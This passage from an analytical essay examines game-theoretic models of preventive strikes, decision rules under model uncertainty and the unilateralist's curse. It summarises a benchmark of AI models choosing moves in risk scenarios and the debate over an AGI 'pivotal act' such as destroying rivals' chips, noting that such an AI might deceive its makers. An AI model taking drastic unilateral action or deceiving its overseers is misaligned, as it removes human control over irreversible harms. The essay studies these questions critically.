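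This record is evidence that a formal model can add something to expert judgement when the experts know the participants well and the outcome is a compromise between known positions. It is weaker evidence about a first strike, because European governments often bargain over policy and leave records of what they wanted, while an analyst considering a first strike has almost no comparable cases. The experts who supply the numbers also have to identify the participants correctly, and the model can't make up for one they leave out.

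### AI systems as analysts

Language models can turn a written description into a formal game. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions Using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which wrote the games as code. The code was valid for 98 percent of the descriptions but represented the right game for only 88 percent, so in about one case in ten the program would have run but solved the wrong game.

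Games with several moves are harder to translate. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, added a separate step for working out what each player knows when it moves, because giving a language model worked examples wasn't enough. Neither study is a good test of choosing a game for a real conflict, where a government's analyst has to discover the players, moves and payoffs. The descriptions in both studies were written to contain a game, so the AI system only had to extract that information from the text.

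In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that choice, although this wasn't their main purpose. They had GPT-5.1 read 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks and decide which of six standard games could describe each one. The model classified 604 entries as involving several parties acting strategically, and matched each of these to three games on average. The instructions encouraged it to include every plausible game, so multiple matches aren't necessarily errors, but they do show that a short description of a risk may contain little information about the payoffs.

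GPT-5.1 then wrote a story with payoffs for each match and graded the results, which left 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival accepts limits, which makes the scenario a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister instead preferred limits on both sides, the same situation would be a stag hunt.

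Two people read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed on the game in 26. This suggests that readers can recognise the games in the stories, but it can't show that the real risks have those payoffs.

Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 AI models, none newer than 2025, with the same model playing both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of all cases, including 77 percent in chicken, 57 percent in the stag hunt and 47 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative move 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2 percent of the time.

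These scores don't measure skill at game theory. Attacking is the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma, so Grok's answers solved the game correctly, even though Cobben and colleagues count them as safety failures.

How the scenarios were presented also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to stories that already described the stakes in words made the models choose equilibrium moves 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and the moves with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often. When the models saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with no story, they chose the equilibrium move 91 percent of the time. A few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely reacted to the added numbers, but others changed their choices a great deal. An official who asked one of the more responsive models for advice might get a more aggressive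 answer just by attaching a payoff table.

Some remedies helped, but others made things worse. Telling models that a neutral mediator had privately recommended a move improved results by 31 points across all the games. In games of chicken, however, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent when the researchers added messages and to 38 percent when they added contracts. With these additions, models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight ahead.

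None of this shows how human strategists would behave. Cobben and colleagues didn't give the scenarios to human decision-makers for comparison. The models faced no consequences, while people in the laboratory games described earlier sometimes attacked out of fear. The models also chose between two options in a prepared story, while a government might spend weeks arguing over what its options are.

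### Are game models forecasts or fables?

Political scientists have long argued about whether formal models are worth the effort. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt accepted that the models in security studies were precise and logically consistent, but complained that they often produced few new ideas and that modelers rarely tested them properly against evidence.

Several modellers replied in the same journal that year. Zagare, in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, and Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argued that logical consistency has to come first, because evidence can't properly test a theory that contradicts itself. A formal model makes it easier to see inconsistencies like the one Zagare found in Schelling, whose leaders are only sometimes rational. But consistency doesn't answer Walt's complaint about evidence. The proof that both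 sides attack in a prisoner's dilemma is consistent, but the conflict being studied may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein claims less for his field. In *Economic Fables* (2012), he compares models to fables, which simplify life to make a point about it, not to predict what will happen. On this view, a government can use the stag hunt to notice that two frightened countries might fight a war neither wants, but not to work out whether its rival is about to attack.

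Green disagrees with this kind of defence. His reply to his commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), suggests that using game theory for purposes other than forecasting may be ill founded if the theory can't forecast. That seems too strong for a model that only prompts someone to ask a question, but it is right about a model that recommends an attack, because the recommendation depends on a forecast of what the rival will do if we wait. Anyone who gives that advice needs evidence for the forecast, even if they call the model a fable.

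Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that one good counterexample can prove a theory false, but a false theory may still be a useful approximation. So even if Field had chosen the right game, his argument that the long peace between the superpowers refuted game theory would not show that its models are useless.

Defenders of formal models also say that informal arguments depend on the same assumptions but leave them unstated. A commenter on *Is Game Theory in Trouble?* (2007) observes that many stories fail when someone tries to model them, because the outcome requires assumptions the teller never imagined. Critics can accept this and still distrust a model's result. The blog post *What's wrong with game theory* (2005) complains that changing the assumption about which strategies are available changes the equilibrium, and that economic theorists resist treating this as a general problem.

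Von Neumann's reported "why not today?", about attacking the Soviet Union, makes sense only if war was coming anyway, the Soviet Union would be more dangerous later, and an American strike would succeed with bearable losses. Writing those assumptions into a model would have let Eisenhower, who doubted that even a victory would be worth having, point to the number he disagreed with, although it would not have made the assumptions true.

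## Deciding whether to act when the model may be wrong

Even if attacking is the only equilibrium of a model, a government still has to decide whether to attack, and it has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Let m be the probability that the model is right. If it is, doing nothing costs L. Attacking costs K whether the model is right or wrong. Doing nothing therefore costs mL on average, and attacking is better only if

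m > K/L

Suppose a preventive strike would kill 50 million people and prevent a war that would kill 150 million. The government should strike only if it thinks the probability that the model is right is more than one-third.

That bar is harder to meet than it may sound, because the analyst had to get six choices right: the players, their moves, the order of play, the payoffs, what each player knows and how long play lasts. If each choice is 80 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. Doing nothing would then lead to 39 million deaths on average, 11 million fewer than the strike. At 70 percent per choice, the chance that all six are right falls to 12 percent.

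The rule also assumes that the strike would work. If it had only a 60 percent chance of preventing the war, the government would need to be 56 percent sure of the model. There may also be better alternatives than doing nothing. Suppose m is 40 percent, and a blockade would kill 5 million people but halve the deaths from the later war. The expected death toll is 60 million for doing nothing, 50 million for the strike and 35 million for the blockade. The strike is then the wrong choice even though it is better than doing nothing, because the blockade is better still.

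K and L can be weighted counts of deaths, since many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A government that gives double weight to each person it kills would need to be two-thirds sure that the model is right before acting.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

The figure of 26 percent can be too low, because some modelling mistakes don't change the advice and the later war might happen for reasons the model left out. If there is a 10 percent chance of that war even when the model is wrong, its total probability is 26 percent plus a tenth of the other 74 percent, or 33.4 percent, which is barely enough to justify the strike.

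This calculation uses a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A risk report can give only P(X | A), because its authors can't fully allow for their own mistakes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real figure is just over one in a million.

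Ord and colleagues were worried about reports that a risk is very small, but they point out that allowing for a flawed argument also lowers very high estimates. Von Neumann reportedly thought war was certain. If his argument had a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the chance of war was 10 percent if the argument was flawed, he should have put the probability of war at 73 percent.

The possible flaws are errors of theory, model and calculation. In a game model, the theory includes the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium, the model is the particular game, and the calculation is solving it. Tan's reversed sign was a calculation error, but errors are much more likely to come from the choice of game.

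A model can fail even when experts understand the theory and know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. An analyst whose model of a game leaves out a player's option to back down makes a similar mistake.

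A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. The physicists who assessed whether black holes from the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth argued that any such black holes would decay, and gave separate arguments that the Earth would probably be safe even if the black holes didn't. Suppose two models identify different dangers that the same strike would prevent, and each has a 26 percent chance of being right. If the models are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 46 percent, which is enough to justify the strike. If they share five of their six assumptions, the chance is only 31 percent. Two models that both leave out the option to back down share an assumption, so together they provide much less support than they seem to.

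Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to show a danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment. For a proposed attack, the red team would try to show that the attack is unnecessary or would make things worse.

### Waiting to learn

A government that is unsure of its model may be able to wait for better evidence. In the strike example, with m at 40 percent, striking now kills 50 million people. If the government could wait and find out for certain whether the model was right, it would strike only in the 40 percent of cases where it was, for an average of 20 million deaths.

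Real evidence is less reliable, and the chance to strike may disappear during the wait. Suppose an intelligence report has an 80 percent chance of being correct. Waiting for the report and then following it leads to 34 million deaths on average if the strike remains possible. If there is a probability x that the strike becomes impossible, the average rises to 34 + 26x million. Waiting is better than striking now as long as x is below about 62 percent. Showing that this is probably the last chance to strike is therefore not enough to justify an immediate attack.

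Waiting has no value if nothing the government could learn would change its mind. If m is 95 percent, the model is still 83 percent likely to be right after a report contradicts it. The government would strike anyway, so waiting would only risk losing the chance to strike.

### Lewis on useless retaliation

Some arguments about nuclear war go wrong by assuming that leaders know things they couldn't know. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a nation that knows retaliating after a surprise attack would do terrible harm to innocent people, but that may need to really intend to retaliate in order to prevent the attack. Forming the intention seems right, even though carrying it out seems wrong.

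In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis agreed that in such a case it would be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it. But he called the case "completely bogus" as a description of American nuclear deterrence, because nobody could know that retaliation would serve no purpose except vengeance.

After a large attack, Lewis writes, a president might know roughly where some of the explosions had been, but he wouldn't know how many people would survive the fallout and disorder, or how many missiles the enemy still had. Surrender might be best, but a counterattack might destroy unfired weapons or stop the war. Field's submarine commander is certain that firing would save nobody, but a real commander wouldn't know that.

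Lewis was equally sceptical of people who were sure that a nuclear war would destroy everything and people who were sure it could be "surgical". He thought we should choose the best gamble given the evidence. In his example, someone has locked the only supply of an antitoxin in a safe during an epidemic and forgotten the combination. Dialling the right number would be best, but they don't know it, so their best gamble is to look for a safecracker.

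Lewis concludes that a counterattack might well be right. His argument shows that the president couldn't be sure retaliation was useless, but the chance that it would help still has to be large enough to justify killing huge numbers of people. He also relies on the factual claim that a country would deter an enemy even if it intended to retaliate only when that might do some good. He thought this was easily true of the Soviet Union, whose leaders he considered cautious.

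### When any one of several actors can act

When many governments can each act alone, the world may be in danger even if each one judges the evidence carefully. Suppose ten governments each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a drastic act is justified. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides whether the action happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises in the paper's model even though everyone wants what is best for all. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported them because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas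 of land.

An actor can reduce the problem without talking to anyone by asking what it should believe if it is the only one who wants to act, since that is when its decision matters most. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone decision-maker should act if their estimate of the benefit is above zero, but when four people can each act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error.

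They also suggest deferring to existing laws or a majority vote. If ten actors each had an independent 5 percent chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the act less than three times in a million. Real governments often rely on the same intelligence, so their errors may not be independent. A vote wouldn't help if all ten believed the same false report. But with shared errors, the chance of a wrongful act would be closer to 5 percent than to the 40 percent chance that at least one of ten independent actors errs.

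Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails about 40 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse.

One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. And if a dissenter is wrong about a nuclear strike, nobody can undo the mistake.

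### Pivotal acts

The curse is relevant to a dispute about AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that the first group to build a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant it to illustrate how powerful the AI would have to be, and he didn't propose doing it.

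Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already criticised the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he disagreed that the first group should destroy its competitors' hardware. It could instead show outsiders what its systems could do and help them regulate the technology. The argument for a pivotal act leaves out this option.

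Critch also thought that planning such an act would do harm. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear an attack and race harder. The group would have to recruit people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and would feel pressure to use its AI before others could stop it. The AI might also be deceiving its makers. Critch wanted humanity to be able to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI companies to be in charge of doing so.

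A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that the world hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations. The commenter thought aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react. About a year later, the commenter conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development than this argument had suggested.

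Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a group thinks a rival's AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. If the group uses its own AGI to stop the rival, that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead. This pivotal act is better than doing nothing. But if regulators have a better than even chance of stopping the rival, leaving it to them is safer. If planning the act makes everyone hurry and raises the group's own risk to 40 percent, leaving it to regulators is safer as long as their chance is above one in three. If their chance is 1 percent, as the commenter's view might imply, the pivotal act is still better.

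That calculation also assumes the act would solve the problem. Another commenter asked what the group would do the day after it destroyed the chips. Governments would treat the group as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The group might then need an AI that could defeat every army, and might end up having to govern the world. An AI that could do all this safely might not be much easier to build than one that was safe in general.

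In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many states and companies could build parts of a protective system, including devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. The challenge is fair because anyone who objects to a drastic act by naming an alternative has to show that the alternative could work.

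Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that unlawful violence against AI companies or researchers wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, because others would continue the work. He instead defends a treaty that would ban further increases in AI capability worldwide and keep the most powerful chips in a limited number of supervised data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt until developers can build superintelligence safely. Governments could lift a halt if its premise turned out to be wrong, but they couldn't undo an attack. A halt would still delay the benefits of AI, and some countries might cheat.

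### Checking the case for a strike

Yudkowsky's treaty would depend on a threat of force. In his example, North Korea, which is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks the treaty's members should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. This would be a preventive strike, since North Korea isn't about to attack anyone.

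The table applies a series of checks to his argument. The checks on the game come before the decision rule, because m and L mean little if the model has the wrong players or moves.

| Check | What counts as passing | The data-centre strike |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Adding or splitting players doesn't change the advice | Unclear: Washington and Beijing might disagree about when to strike |
| Moves | Every realistic milder option is in the model and does worse | Incomplete: diplomacy comes first, but the argument doesn't compare a strike with sabotage or a blockade |
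| Payoffs | The evidence distinguishes what the rival wants from what it fears | Unclear: North Korea might want the site mainly as a bargaining chip |
| Order and information | Striking first brings a real gain, and the attacker knows what it is hitting | Passes only if the chips are all at known sites |
| Equilibrium | The grim outcome survives plausible errors in payoffs and beliefs | Unclear: North Korea might shut the site if it believed the threat |
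| Length of play | Later responses couldn't prevent the loss | Passes if the site could soon produce an uncontrollable AI |
| Argument error | A red team can't break the argument, and an independent model agrees | Not yet tested |
| Decision rule | m exceeds K/L, counting failure, milder options and harm caused by the act | Depends on the strike's side effects |
| Waiting | Delay would cost more than new evidence is worth | Depends on how close the site is to a dangerous AI |
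| Who decides | Others with the same evidence and the power to act agree | Passes if the treaty's members approve the strike |

An argument that fails one check may still be right, but the analyst has to fix the problem before anyone acts on the argument. Here, the analyst would need to compare the strike with sabotage and a blockade, and find out how close the site was to producing a dangerous AI.

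The decision rule needs particular care when the possible loss is human extinction. Suppose the strike has a 5 percent chance of provoking a nuclear attack that kills 10 million people, or 500,000 deaths on average. If the data centre could kill all 8 billion people, K/L is one in 16,000, so almost any suspicion would justify a strike.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry, Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous disaster seems to outweigh everything else. It argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but the chance that a particular data centre would cause the disaster could be much smaller.

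The strike might also make extinction more likely. Suppose it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point by destroying the site, but raises it by 2 points because the treaty collapses and other countries hide their AI projects. The strike then causes a net 80 million deaths on average, before counting any retaliation. When L is this large, K has to include the chance that acting causes the same catastrophe.

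Without a treaty, the case for the strike is much weaker, even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger. Companies elsewhere would continue their work, so destroying one site would delay the result only slightly.

### Comforting models

A model can also make doing nothing seem safe. Suppose an analyst proves that neither of two nuclear powers would ever attack, and the government therefore cancels a plan to disperse its missiles. The proof depends on the same six choices. If each is 80 percent likely to be right, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

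Suppose dispersal would cost $10 billion and a successful surprise attack would do $10 trillion in damage. Dispersal is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1 percent chance of preventing such an attack. If only 1 percent of the cases in which the model is wrong would lead to an attack that dispersal prevents, the chance is 0.74 percent, more than seven times the threshold. Doubts about the model that weigh against an expensive strike therefore support dispersal, because it costs little compared with the damage it could prevent.

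Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in ten million. So a small doubt about an argument that the risk is low can matter a great deal when the possible loss is large enough.

People who want to do nothing sometimes ask for firm probabilities before considering a precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so it too requires an estimate, however rough. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on.

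The checks in the table apply here too. In Tan's model, for example, players deploy at an expected loss because they fear that a rival will deploy first. That fear is missing from the argument that the race needs no outside control because no company would release an AGI that was likely to kill its own staff.
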